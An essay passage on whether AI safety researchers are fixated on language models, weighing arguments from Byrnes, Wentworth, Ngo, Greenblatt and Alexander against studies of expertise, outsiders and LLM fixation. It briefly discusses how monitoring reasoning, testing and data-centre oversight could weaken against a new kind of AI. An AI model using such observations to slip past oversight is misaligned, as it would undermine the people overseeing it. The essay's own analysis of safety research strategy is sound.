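Even that researcher may never have had to question some assumptions. Language models differ in size, training and ability, but a researcher may have worked only with models that stay the same after release and write out their reasoning in words. The parts of people's knowledge that they never need to revise could become entrenched even in a fast-moving field. This goes beyond what Dane proposed, but the house-price example suggests how it could happen. Bankers dealt with constantly changing markets while an assumption about house prices went unchallenged. Safety researchers might likewise adopt new tests and training methods quickly but be slow to notice that a system no longer stays the same after its release.

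Dane's second condition is less favourable to safety researchers. Many of them attend mainly to language models, so the theory predicts that they will be more entrenched than colleagues who also work on robots or game-playing systems, or who follow a field such as medicine. This prediction depends on how broadly the domain is defined. If the domain is AI as a whole, someone who moves from language models to robots hasn't left it. The definition should probably be narrower, since the chess specialists lost much of their advantage when only the opening changed.

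How much entrenchment would harm these researchers depends on how much of their knowledge still applied. On a system that closely resembled language models, experienced researchers would probably still do better overall than newcomers, as the bridge experts did. The tax study suggests that the risk is greater on questions where the new system reverses a rule that researchers have followed for years. Newcomers might answer those questions correctly more often, even if they were worse at almost everything else.

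## The charge that AI safety researchers are fixed on language models, and the replies

Several people in AI safety have accused their own field of something close to entrenchment. They say that most of it works on language models and would be badly prepared if another kind of AI overtook language models. Nobody on either side of this argument appears to cite Luchins, Bilalić or Dane, and the critics often don't distinguish between failures that the psychologists treated separately. Researchers might neglect other kinds of AI out of ignorance, by choice, or because employers and funders reward work on language models, whatever the researchers think. The neglect is an Einstellung effect only if a familiar approach blocks a better one.

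### How concentrated the field is

The highest estimate comes from Steven Byrnes (2025), who studies how to make AI safe if it comes to work like the human brain. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he says he thinks that probably more than 95% of people in AI alignment, safety and governance see language models as on a smooth path to *superintelligence*, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in nearly every domain. As a check, he looked at the Alignment Forum, where safety researchers post their work. He scrolled through 20 posts before finding one that was neither about today's language models nor based on the assumption that they would keep improving until they became superintelligent.

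A run of 20 posts can't support such an exact figure. Even if 14% of posts were about something else, 20 posts in a row about language models would still turn up about one time in 20. The check also treats what people write about as evidence of what they believe, but people can write about today's models while expecting different ones to replace them. And the forum may not represent the field, because new authors must win existing members' trust before they can join.

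*Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 safety experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024, that covered the belief itself. Of the 11 who gave clear answers, seven expected the first human-level AI to resemble language models such as GPT-4, with some changes, and four expected something quite different. That majority is 64%, well short of 95%. The interviewer chose people partly to get a range of opinions, which probably made the minority look larger than it was. On the other hand, nobody was available from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older safety organisation whose researchers mostly worked on theory. Opinion may also have moved towards language models since then.

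Money and people are concentrated too. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field based mainly in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where funders and researchers often know each other socially. Coefficient Giving, which is also Transformer's main funder, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. The article argues that researchers cluster around a few approaches instead of trying a wider range. Its main example is mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a neural network, although Google DeepMind has pulled back from some of that work. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers associated with them.

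The field's concentration on language models is poor evidence that experience narrows people's thinking, though its researchers could share an unquestioned assumption, as bankers on the same board might. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, have risen about twentyfold in three years. Many of the people entering the popular topics have hardly any experience, and they may be going where they can find mentors and grants.

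Concentration on popular methods matters most if those methods would all fail together. Many researchers hope to combine several imperfect safeguards so that one catches what another misses, but this works only if they fail for different reasons. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares alignment techniques and tentatively concludes that they share many of their weaknesses, though they also differ a good deal. A change in how AI works could expose a shared weakness. For example, monitoring a system's written reasoning and training it on people's ratings of its answers are different methods, but both are much easier with a system that works in words.

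### "Of course that's possible"

Byrnes objects both to the number of researchers working on language models and to how researchers think. He says that many, when asked directly whether AI methods might change in important ways before superintelligence, reply, "Oh yes, of course that's possible," but answer any other question about the future of AI as if they expect no such change.

This part of the charge describes something close to blocking. The researchers in Byrnes's account know about the possibility but don't think of it when it would matter. They resemble the students who noticed that the triangle had appeared early and still clicked on the two squares first.

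Safety researchers may talk mostly about language models simply because they think these are the most likely route to *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI that can do roughly whatever people can do with their minds. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who replied to Byrnes, thought there was about a 65% chance that language models would be the main route if AGI arrives before 2035. Someone with that estimate has good reason to talk about language models most of the time, and may mention the other 35% only when asked. Greenblatt also said that he had no strong view on whether language models would reach superintelligence and that his other opinions didn't depend much on it. Byrnes's description may fit other people better, but it is an impression from conversation, and nobody has recorded the questions and answers that would test it.

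An interviewer could test this charge with something like a one-solution problem, by asking researchers how to make superintelligent AI safe and then asking again with language models ruled out. Researchers who had good ideas only the second time would look blocked. Those who had no ideas either time would lack the knowledge, and those who could explain why they had set the alternatives aside would have made a deliberate choice.

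Byrnes spends most of his post on a different argument, that these researchers are wrong about where AI is heading. His main evidence is the human brain. He sees the cortex, its folded outer layer, as a fairly uniform learning system that starts with random connections. Its design has to be simple enough to fit in the human genome, yet people invented farming, computers and rockets without any change to it. He concludes that there is a way of learning much more powerful than today's AI methods, and that someone may work out how to copy it.

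Byrnes thinks that language models get nearly all their power from imitating human text, and that this will limit them to roughly what people already know. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself. Children who grow up without a grammatical language create one, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language. Byrnes doubts that a language model trained on no grammatical text would do the same.

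Byrnes expects the new method to arrive in perhaps 5 to 25 years and then develop very quickly. He thinks that going from the first impressive results to superintelligence might take no more than two years and 30 person-years of research. AI 2027, a well-known forecast based on language models, puts the same step at millions of person-years. Byrnes also guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train a system as capable as a person.

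If he is right, several safety methods would be less effective. Tests would reveal less about a system that kept learning afterwards. Governments that monitored giant data centres would miss the tens of thousands of people able to build such a system without one. Most importantly, researchers would have to prepare while the new method still looked unimportant, because they would have almost no time left once it did something impressive.

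Events since 2025 have made his low expectations of language models harder to defend. He predicted that they would remain useful tools, like search engines or programming software, and never become independent researchers. Yet *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that models' capabilities are still growing exponentially and that developers have begun using AI to speed up AI development. A brain-like method could still prove far stronger. But if language models lead to superintelligence, concentrating on them will have been the right decision, whether or not researchers considered the alternatives.

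Byrnes regards the risks from language models as the lesser problem, but he wishes the people working on them luck and says he wouldn't discourage anyone from planning for the possibility that he is wrong. His point is that very few people are preparing in case he is right.

### Searching under the streetlight

John Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, compares the field to a drunk man who lost his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. Wentworth thinks most safety researchers work on problems where progress is easy and neglect the ones that will decide whether humanity survives superintelligence.

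He explains this mainly by selection, using two imaginary newcomers. Alice works on how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows when people can't check its answers. After a few months she understands why the problem is so hard, sees that she is making no progress and moves into policy. Bob works on debate, a method in which AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. He gets small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him, and over time the field fills up with people like him.

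The field could drift towards easy problems even if every researcher in it had an open mind, because funders can measure progress much more easily than its importance. Alice judges her own progress correctly, and Bob does produce results. Wentworth suspects that similar incentives operate inside AI companies, where a chief executive who wants to build powerful AI quickly will prefer a theory of safety that allows it.

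The example of a third newcomer, Carol, is closer to what the psychologists study. She is working on the same problem as Alice when she realises that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She briefly wonders whether a solution could do without the sensors. Nothing comes to mind in the first few seconds, so she "reflexively flinches away" and returns to something easier. Afterwards she finds a reason why the easier work is useful.

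Carol gives up as quickly as the chess players did when they looked for a shorter checkmate. The players could find the better move once the familiar one stopped working, but Wentworth thinks Carol couldn't solve the hard problem even without an easy one to turn to, because she doesn't know enough. He blames the way the field recruits, largely through effective altruism clubs at universities. The students who join are mostly typical science and engineering undergraduates. In his experience, people need roughly the skill of a physics PhD to see where to begin.

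He therefore blames incentives, ignorance and, to a lesser extent, avoidance. His argument does not support the idea that experience makes people worse researchers. All three of his characters are beginners, and he proposes recruiting people with many more years of technical study, although he would keep them mostly separate from the existing field.

Wentworth says he is assuming that most researchers avoid the hard problems, and refers readers to other essays for the argument. Many of his colleagues disagree. In a later review, one wrote that he was wrong about checkable facts, including the technical background of people in the MATS programme. The same reviewer argued that much of what he criticises is a sensible preference for problems that people can make progress on, which would mean researchers are choosing those problems deliberately. Another reviewer found the idea that researchers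 flinch from hard problems insightful, but thought they could also do excellent work by following their curiosity, without confronting the whole problem directly.

Leo Gao, another safety researcher, replied with an example from the history of AI. Specialists in language and vision used to say that neural networks only matched patterns and missed the essence of intelligence. Researchers who simply made the networks larger then got further than the specialists. Gao concluded that progress on a hard problem doesn't always look like work on its core. The example also illustrates the worry that experience makes researchers miss better approaches, because the people who underrated neural networks included some who knew the older methods best.

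### Criticism from Richard Ngo, and a case at DeepMind

Richard Ngo, who used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI, has criticised the concepts that safety researchers use. In *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, Ngo (2026) uses "ontology" to mean the concepts with which a field describes its subject. He once put a great deal of effort into explaining the dangers of advanced AI in machine learning terms. He now values that work much less, and says he would have told his younger self and the rest of the field to pay less attention to those terms.

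Of the criticisms made in 2026, this one comes closest to blocking. Concepts can guide attention much as schemas do, so researchers who describe every system by its training data and test scores may fail to notice a danger that those terms leave out. But Ngo also recalls that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) pushed hard for researchers to use machine-learning concepts. In a passage quoted in *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, he says the field gave up some clarity for "conformity to the ML ontology". That suggests outside pressure more than a failure to notice. He is also unsure about Owain Evans's work on "out-of-context reasoning", where machine-learning terms seem to have helped people run interesting experiments.

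Another of Ngo's essays, *What just happened?* (2026), is mainly about incentives. He argues that the desire for money, prestige and closeness to power led safety researchers to find reasons for work that mostly made AI more capable. But he concedes that events have so far borne out an argument the researcher Paul Christiano made about a decade ago, that AGI might come from existing methods, without any fundamentally new understanding of intelligence. Researchers who prepared for that possibility have therefore guessed well so far.

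The same essay has the best real example of experienced AI researchers being slow to accept a better approach. Around 2018, DeepMind's most senior scientists had firm views about which algorithms would matter. The few people there who thought seriously about AGI mostly believed that a system would have to learn by acting in a world, so one team developed a huge virtual world called Gaia. DeepMind paid fairly little attention to OpenAI's first two GPT models. That changed after Geoffrey Irving arrived from OpenAI and argued that language already contains what people have learned from the world. In 2020 he helped start DeepMind's first large language model. When a later team used people's ratings to turn such a model into a chatbot, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, expected it to fail because the method "seemed too easy".

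In the *Big Picture AI Safety* interviews, the safety researcher Daniel Filan recalled that after DeepMind's program AlphaGo learned to play the board game Go better than any human, many people expected the first generally intelligent system to look like AlphaGo. He wondered whether people were now making the same mistake with language models.

Still, the DeepMind case is not clearly an Einstellung effect. Hassabis knew about language models but doubted them because he thought words without any experience of the world would be of limited value. He considered the alternative and misjudged it. Irving was also an expert, but his experience came from a company that had bet on language. The difference seems to have come from where each person had worked, which fits Dane's view better than the idea that experience in general blinds people. The account also relies partly on Ngo's memory.

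The critics could also be accused of being fixed on their own preferred approaches. Byrnes has worked on brain-like AI for years, and Wentworth prefers theory in the style of physics. An early contributor to the theory Ngo favours doubted, in a comment on an earlier essay in Ngo's series, that the theory had much to do with the AI systems now being built.

### Whether a new kind of AI would arrive gradually

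Many researchers reply that a new kind of AI would develop from the current one slowly enough for them to adapt. Greenblatt makes the most detailed case in a comment on Byrnes's post, arguing that new technologies usually work badly before they work well. He thinks developers would first build a weak version of the new method, perhaps combined with a language model and running on enormous amounts of computing power. He expects that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone will use a much larger computer to train a system that automates a large part of AI research.

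He also doubts that a simple idea leads to quick results. The core of a modern language model would fit in a 30-page guide, yet it took people many years to develop. Developers could speed up the early stages by letting a brain-like system imitate human text as well, which would make progress more gradual.

Byrnes and Greenblatt disagree about what Go shows. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned from scratch by playing against itself. Byrnes says that getting such a program to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, while going far beyond it took very little more. Greenblatt estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power raised the program's skill by two to four standard deviations, measured against human players. Going from skilled to strongly superhuman play, a gain of about 5.5 standard deviations, would then take roughly 30 to 300 times as much computing power.

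For the AI systems that first match top human experts, he expects each tenfold increase in computing power to yield a gain of only about 1.2 standard deviations. If that rate held throughout, a gain of 5.5 standard deviations would take 10^(5.5/1.2), or about 38,000 times as much computing power. Better algorithms could supply part of the gain, but there would probably still be time to see what was coming.

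Byrnes replies that the weak versions of the new method would impress few people and get little attention, because it would do nothing language models couldn't already do until nearly all its parts were in place. He also thinks a habit of repeating what others say would hinder a system trying to understand things for itself. He compares language models to the older Go programs and the new method to AlphaGo. Greenblatt points out that this comparison implies language models will already be doing a large share of human work when the new method arrives, so the breakthrough would come in a world quite unlike today's.

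The length of the transition affects how much harm fixation could do, though nobody can settle by argument how long it will be. Greenblatt expects it to last from six months to a few years, and possibly as long as a decade. In that case, researchers who began with the wrong approach could watch it fail on a weak system and look for another. On Byrnes's account, they might not get that chance.

Confidence in gradual change also affects how researchers judge their progress. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* relies on the trend in current models, which do better on several measures of alignment as they become more capable but are not improving fast enough to keep up with the rising stakes. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) is more hopeful than its author would have been five years earlier, mainly because of the properties of language models and progress in aligning them. Both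 judgements rest on good evidence about today's systems, but they would be of little use for assessing a system without those properties.

### What would still be useful

Some researchers would study language models even if they expected something else to replace them. Of the seven interviewees in *Big Picture AI Safety* who expected human-level AI to resemble language models, two said safety work should concentrate on this possibility however likely it was. They argued that people can examine language models now, while nobody can examine a system that doesn't exist or predict how to prepare for it. *Big Picture AI Safety* compares this to watching out for a truck heading towards you, even though heart disease is more likely to kill you. These two interviewees chose to focus on language models, so their focus was not an Einstellung effect.

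Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, accepts that no method proposed so far would solve the whole problem of aligning superintelligence, but he has argued that work on limited methods can still be useful later. Present methods might become ingredients of better ones. They might also be good enough to align slightly superhuman systems, which could then help with the rest. Even if every method failed, researchers would have gained skills and organisations they could use again. Whatever else the eventual solution requires, he expects it to involve machine-learning research, arguments about strategy, and large, well-coordinated teams.

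Shlegeris himself raises the main objection, which is that much of the older research on computer vision and language now looks wasted because deep learning solved the same problems in a different way. He also complains that people who work on limited methods often slide from calling the work useful to hoping it will be enough.

His argument is mostly about more powerful systems, and it is less certain to apply to systems of a different kind. The bridge experiments support part of it, since experts kept much of their advantage after the rules changed. Teams that know how to design a careful experiment or check a surprising result would probably keep much of theirs too. But general skill didn't stop strong chess players from missing the shorter checkmate, and a capable team might likewise improve a familiar method when it should be looking for another. His argument therefore gives some reason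 to expect experienced researchers to do better than newcomers, but it doesn't show that they would find the best approach.

Others think a new method would change less than the critics suppose. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander (2026) describes AI's history as a family tree and asks how recent an ancestor AGI would share with language models. Neural networks date from the 1950s, modern deep learning from about 2010, and the transformer, the design behind today's language models, from 2017. Training chatbots on human ratings followed in 2022, and models that reason at length before answering in 2024. Alexander thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks and probably deep learning, so even a new method would share much with current systems.

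Safety researchers could likewise ask what each of their methods depends on. Studying the numbers inside a system depends on its being a neural network, which is a very old design. Reading its written reasoning depends on a feature only a few years old. If a new kind of system were still a neural network but didn't reason in writing, the first method might survive with a lot of reworking, while the second could become useless. Three of the four interviewees who discussed the point expected human-level AI to be made of neural networks. But Greenblatt thought it might need to reason in something other than words.

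Alexander also estimates how soon a new method might arrive, using *Lindy's law*, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as much longer as it already has. In a common version of the rule, the chance of a new advance within t years is t / (T + t), where T is the number of years since the last one. This matches his estimates of a 25% chance within about three years for an advance as important as the transformer, and within about five years for one as important as deep learning.

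| Years from 2026 | Chance of an advance as important as the transformer | Chance of an advance as important as deep learning |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 16% |
| 5 | 36% | 24% |
| 10 | 53% | 38% |
| 25 | 74% | 61% |

These numbers are rough because each column relies on a single date and the rule uses no information about AI. Alexander thinks the actual wait will probably be shorter, because the field has many more researchers than before and AI has begun to help them.

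He wrote the essay for people who say that AGI must be far away because it needs a new method, and he says little in it about safety research. He expects companies to turn to new methods only if language models stop improving, and he expects progress to continue from that point at about the same speed. Researchers would then not face the sudden jump that Byrnes fears. But a one-in-four chance of a major new method within three to five years is a good reason to work out now which safety methods would still work after it.

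## Whether puzzle results carry over to years of research

Luchins's participants worked alone for a few minutes on puzzles whose answers the experimenter knew. Researchers work for years, among colleagues and rivals, on problems that may have no better answer than the one they already have. A long career may strengthen the habit of using a familiar method, as Luchins's practice puzzles did, but the extra time and contact with other researchers could also break it.

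### How research differs from a puzzle

Having more time should weaken the effect. The chess players stopped looking after about ten seconds, and time pressure made the water-jar effect much stronger, whereas a scientist can return to a problem for months. But people use extra time to search only if they think there is something left to find. *Learning Critical Testing Literacy Through Puzzles* (2026) quotes someone who had tried the nine-dot puzzle: "I filled in the first thing that worked." Years in a field also leave researchers with software, students and a reputation that depend on one method, which gives them reasons to keep it even after noticing a better one.

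People solving a puzzle also know that it has an answer. The chess players knew they were looking for the shortest win, but nobody tells a researcher that a better method exists. This should make the Einstellung effect stronger in research. It also makes the effect hard to recognise, because often there is no better method and the researcher is right to keep the old one.

The number of people matters most, because a field needs only one person to see the better approach. But large numbers help only if some of those people have a fair chance of seeing what the rest miss. Two of the 11 chess masters found the shorter checkmate. At that rate, the chance that at least one of ten masters working separately would find it is 1 − (9/11)¹⁰, or about 87%. None of the 11 candidate masters found it, so adding more of them might have helped very little.

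After a researcher finds a better approach, other people must recognise it. Any chess player can verify a checkmate in seconds, but a new line of research may need money and years of work before anyone can judge it. *Innovating with Generative AI* (De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues, 2026) reviews how organisations choose between ideas. It reports that panels come to share unstated views of what looks promising, that evaluators mark down original ideas because their value is uncertain, and that junior employees often keep quiet in front of senior ones. Reviewers can therefore strengthen the Einstellung effect even when somebody in the field has escaped it.

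Rivals and newcomers should weaken the effect, because rivals gain by finding what others have missed and newcomers have no old habits to overcome. They help less if the rivals copy whoever is ahead and the newcomers learn from the same few people. De Freitas and colleagues describe design contests in which entrants could see the leading entries. The designs were better on average than in contests that hid those entries, but less original. A field whose members all read the same successful papers may also produce better work on average but fewer original ideas.

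On balance, a field should be less prone to the Einstellung effect than its typical member, as long as its members know different methods and unusual ideas get a hearing. In AI safety, the methods researchers know may not differ very much, since so much of the field's work concerns language models.

### Mathematicians after the Soviet collapse

Studies of working scientists are more realistic than puzzle experiments, but they mostly compare careers and can't test whether someone picks a familiar solution over a better one. In *Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier*, Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili studied who does best when a field suddenly speeds up. They looked at mathematics after the Soviet system collapsed, when foreign mathematicians suddenly gained access to major advances that the Soviet government had kept from the rest of the world. Some subfields, such as integral equations, received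 far more new material than others.

The study followed 6,358 mathematicians outside the Soviet Union from 1980 to 2000. The researchers measured how widely each person had published before the collapse with the index

1 − √(s₁² + s₂² + … + s₃₃²)

Here each s is the share of the person's papers in one of 33 subfields. Someone who published in only one subfield scores 0, and someone who split their papers equally between two scores 0.29. The researchers called people who scored 0 specialists and those in the top tenth, who scored above 0.29, generalists. They measured output by counting each paper as one plus the number of citations it later received.

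| Comparison | Relative change in output after the collapse |
|---|---|
| Specialists compared with generalists, in slow subfields | −22% |
| Specialists compared with generalists, in fast subfields | +43% |
| Generalists in fast subfields compared with generalists in slow ones | −37% |
| Specialists in fast subfields compared with specialists in slow ones | +16% |

Teodoridis and colleagues report a gain of 83% for specialists in fast subfields, but that figure is relative to slow subfields, where specialists lost ground. The net gain over generalists is the 43% shown in the table (0.78 × 1.83 = 1.43). The results were similar when the researchers compared 2,038 specialists with 2,038 generalists who had closely matching publication records. They also held among authors in Japan, which had no documented immigration of Soviet mathematicians, so competition from immigrants does not explain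 them.

This is evidence against the simple view that deep knowledge of one area stops people from using new ideas. The specialists probably knew the gaps in their subject and could quickly see which Soviet results would fill them. But their relative gain came more from the generalists' decline than from their own improvement. It was also partly social, because specialists in fast-moving subfields became more popular as collaborators while generalists there lost collaborators.

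Specialists fell behind in slow subfields, as one would expect if habit had narrowed their thinking. Teodoridis and colleagues discuss the Einstellung effect as one drawback of specialising, but they also offer the simpler explanation that specialists run out of new ways to combine the ideas in their own area. The study cannot separate the two explanations. The pattern fits Dane's claim that changing surroundings keep experts flexible, although nobody measured how flexible these mathematicians were.

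The study compared specialists with generalists, not experienced researchers with inexperienced ones. In its matched comparison, the two groups had begun publishing at about the same time. Citations are also an imperfect measure of whether researchers found the best approach. If everyone in a subfield overlooked the same method, they would still cite one another's work.

When an expert is stuck for lack of information, outsiders could easily think that a familiar solution is keeping him from seeing a better one. Persi Diaconis of Harvard, for example, had been stuck for 20 years on a problem about how ordered sets become disordered, and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. A Soviet mathematician then told him that colleagues in the Soviet Union had done a great deal of work on such problems. Diaconis had lacked information and was actively looking for it, so a familiar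 solution was not holding him back.

Teodoridis and colleagues warn that their result may not hold in a scientific revolution, when a discovery undermines the foundations of a field. The Soviet theorems added to what specialists knew without disproving it. Language-model specialists might have an advantage with a new training technique but not with a new kind of AI system.

Researchers who change subject also face what Hill and colleagues, in a 2025 Nature paper, called the "pivot penalty": the further they move from their earlier work, the less impact their new work tends to have. An anonymous reviewer, in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), praised the data but suggested other explanations, including the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer. The reviewer also thought the paper gave too little attention to the benefits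 of changing subject.

If the penalty is real, a fresh perspective does not usually make up for lost knowledge. A low average can still include a few very successful moves, and those may matter more than the typical result to a field looking for one better approach. The penalty would also give safety researchers a sensible reason to keep working on language models, since they could lose several productive years by moving.

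### What outsiders' successes show

People who think experts are blinkered often point to outsiders who solved problems that experts could not. In a famous case, the British Parliament offered a prize of up to £20,000 in 1714 for a way to find a ship's longitude at sea. Isaac Newton, who advised the board that judged the entries, insisted that only astronomy could provide the answer. John Harrison, an unknown carpenter and clockmaker, solved the problem with a clock.

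Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009), in *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, studied 166 scientific problems that the company InnoCentive posted from the laboratories of 26 firms. Anyone could enter, and the firms judged the solutions without knowing who had sent them. The firms' own scientists had already tried and failed to solve most of the problems, in some cases for years. Outside solvers solved 49 of them, or about 30%.

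This impressive result took a great many people. InnoCentive had up to 80,000 registered members. Of these, 14,659 opened at least one full problem description, 993 submitted a solution and 59 won a prize, so about 94% of those who submitted never won.

When many outsiders attempt a problem, one of them may solve it after insiders have failed, even if each insider had a better chance. Suppose ten insiders each have a 5% chance of solving a problem and a hundred outsiders each have a 1% chance. The probability that at least one insider succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. For the outsiders it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The outsiders are more likely to produce a solution even though the example assumes no Einstellung effect.

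The firms' choice of problems further biases the comparison against insiders. Firms had no need to post problems that their own staff had solved, so the study could not count the insiders' successes.

Jeppesen and Lakhani partly avoid the problem of numbers by comparing solvers with one another. In a survey, they asked people who had submitted solutions to rate, from 1 to 7, how far the problem lay from their own expertise. Among the 320 people with complete answers, each additional point of distance raised the odds of winning by 3.3%. This effect is small, and the evidence for it weakened when the researchers left out people who had worked in teams. Winners were also about twice as likely as other solvers to answer the survey, and they may have judged the distance differently after succeeding.

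Women who submitted solutions won more often than men, which Jeppesen and Lakhani attribute to women's position outside the scientific establishment. But the survey sample included only seven women who had won. The paper also suggests that women may wait until they are surer of an idea before submitting it, which could explain the difference even if they think as conventionally as men.

These outsiders were not beginners. Nearly two-thirds of those surveyed had a PhD, and the winners spent an average of 112 hours on their solutions, compared with 33 for the others. Almost three-quarters of the winners based their answer at least partly on a solution that they or someone else had already developed. An outsider's advantage may therefore come from having different habits. In one case the paper describes, a physicist solved a chemical engineering problem by applying knowledge of electromagnetism,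 which may have been the most familiar idea to a physicist.

Recruiting outsiders is still a promising remedy for fixation, since it can work regardless of why insiders failed, and nobody has to prove that they were blocked. Jeppesen and Lakhani point out that it does require a clear problem and an agreed way to recognise a solution. An AI safety organisation could offer a prize for a faster way to detect a known fault in a model. A prize for a method that keeps a future system safe would be much harder to offer, because nobody could yet test the entries. Outsiders might be most useful on smaller parts of the problem, but insiders would decide how to divide it up.

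Another option is to show experts a wider range of material. Lazar, Lifshitz and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Experts are Essential for Creativity in the Algorithmic Age*, report that experts produced 11% more creative solutions when they used a search tool designed to show varied information. With standard search tools, they did no better than novices. This suggests that the information experts see while working can matter as much as their existing knowledge.

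### Traps for language models

AI assistants could be an easy source of outside views, since a language model is trained on text about far more subjects than any researcher has read about. But the model could also pick up people's habits, because common solutions appear in that text more often than rare ones. *Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings* (2023) tested models for the Einstellung effect with puzzles from the British quiz show Only Connect, in which misleading clues suggest the wrong groups.

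*Limitations of Large Language Models in Clinical Problem-Solving Arising from Inflexible Reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) uses similar traps from medicine. Each of its 100 multiple-choice questions brings to mind a standard response that makes no sense in that case. One patient has an invented condition that leaves him with no brain. He is lethargic and takes two drugs that make bleeding more likely. Doctors would normally worry about bleeding in the brain, which he cannot have, but OpenAI's GPT-4o recommended treatment to reverse the drugs. The correct answer was to ask for more of the patient's history.

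Another question describes a boy who was born without a left arm and recently lost part of his right one. A nurse reports a very low blood pressure from the right arm. OpenAI's o1 model identified the reading as unreliable, then recommended taking it again on the boy's forehead, which is impossible. It followed the usual practice of rechecking a doubtful measurement even though none of the answer options offered a sensible place to do so.

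The best models in this first test, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1, answered 50% and 48% of the questions correctly, while five physicians averaged 66%. Less than a year later, much the same team repeated the test with newer models in *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving* (Shidara, Prem and colleagues, 2026). Claude 4.1 Opus averaged 75%, and GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a version of Grok 4 also matched the physicians. Models that reason at length before answering did better than those that reply immediately, much as extra time helped on the water jars.

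Shidara and colleagues also picked out the 20 questions that at least three of the five physicians had answered wrongly. The physicians averaged 36% on these, while the five best models were reliably correct on 55% to 70%. The researchers suggest that models may be less susceptible to the effect than people. But the comparison favors the models, because the researchers chose questions on which these physicians had done badly. Choosing the 20 questions that a model found hardest would have had the opposite bias. The result does show that different questions mislead models and people, so either can catch some of the other's mistakes.

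*MedEinst* (2026) reaches a much less favourable conclusion with another set of medical cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro was good at ordinary diagnosis but had a "bias trap rate" of 60.9%, well above that of some less capable models. The paper attributes this to stronger models learning the usual patterns so well that they rely too heavily on their first diagnosis. This explanation resembles the old claim that experience blinds people, while the clinical retest is closer to the claim that greater ability protects them.

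The two results may differ because the tests set different kinds of traps. A missing brain rules out a brain haemorrhage, so a model that checks its reasoning can find one fact that settles the question. *MedEinst* uses subtle evidence against the obvious diagnosis, which a model has to weigh as well as notice. Difficulty also mattered in chess, where strong players avoided the effect on easy problems but not on hard ones. Research is probably more like the subtle cases, since a familiar method seldom fails for a reason as obvious as a missing brain. Both tests used models released before 2026, so they may understate what current models can do.

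A model's context also affects how likely it is to keep a wrong answer. *AhaPro* (2026) tested this with rebuses, puzzles in which pictures stand for words. It took wrong answers that two models had reached and had each model continue under two conditions that gave it different histories. One model kept its wrong answer 57% of the time in one condition and 25% in the other. For the second model, the figures were 48% and 9%. Unlike with a colleague, a user can change a model's history by starting again with different material.

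### Looking for new ideas with AI

Questions with one correct answer test only part of what researchers need, because a new approach often begins with a list of possible ideas. Models tend to return to familiar ideas when making such lists, too. *IDEAFix* (2026) found that their ideas became more novel when they were asked for something "wild, bold, surprising, unconventional, even absurd" and told to go beyond the usual categories. The improvement was consistent but moderate, and the ideas remained too similar to one another. Luchins's "Don't be blind" warning helped more, but his participants were working on problems where a simple, better answer was available.

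De Freitas and colleagues recommend asking a model for short summaries of its ideas, then telling it to make them bolder and more distinct before it develops any of them. According to research they review, this makes a model's ideas considerably more varied but does almost nothing for people. They also suggest asking the model how an uninformed outsider would approach the problem. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that such a role acts like a person's mental model and can itself cause fixation. Asking for several different outsiders' approaches would be safer than relying on one.

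A model can also make its user's thinking more fixed. De Freitas and colleagues describe how this could happen to someone who passively accepts its suggestions. The model proposes typical ideas, and reading them makes less typical ones harder to recall. Their article is a review, so it does not test the whole sequence, but each step has some support. After seeing some items from a set, people remember fewer of the rest, the memory effect that Bilalić and colleagues compared with chess.

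The greater danger may be to the field as a whole. Ten researchers who think separately give it ten chances to notice a better approach. If all ten consult models trained on much the same text, their ideas will overlap and the field will have fewer chances, even if each researcher becomes more productive. De Freitas and colleagues cite evidence that this is already happening in creative work.

FQxI's *Risky Business* describes a 2026 study in Nature by James Evans and colleagues, who examined 41 million research papers and used a language model to identify those produced with AI's help. Scientists who used AI published more than three times as many papers as other scientists and advanced faster in their careers, but AI tools favoured established fields over new ideas. This is a sign, though not proof, that AI narrows scientists' thinking. Established fields also have more data for AI to work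 on, and ambitious scientists may choose both AI and popular subjects.

People's habits also limit what they get from an AI assistant. Liu, Karimnazarov and White (2025), in *Trapped by Expectations*, asked 450 people to work through a decision with ChatGPT. Those used to search engines wrote structured queries and rarely changed them, while frequent users of voice assistants gave short commands. People wrote more detailed and varied prompts when the answers were worse than they expected. A researcher who gets a competent answer about a familiar method has no such reason to ask again.

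Changing the order of work could reduce these risks. De Freitas and colleagues recommend that people first write down ideas privately, then pool them anonymously and review them together. A safety team could do this before anyone used an AI assistant, then ask several models for approaches missing from the list. This would prevent the models' familiar suggestions from reducing the variety of the members' own ideas.

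## Whether safety researchers would notice a familiar method failing

Sheridan and Reingold's chess experts dropped the familiar move when it was a blunder, but nearly half of them kept it when it was second best. This suggests that AI safety researchers would probably drop a familiar method if it produced nonsense, and that they are most at risk of fixation when the method still gives plausible results on a new kind of system.

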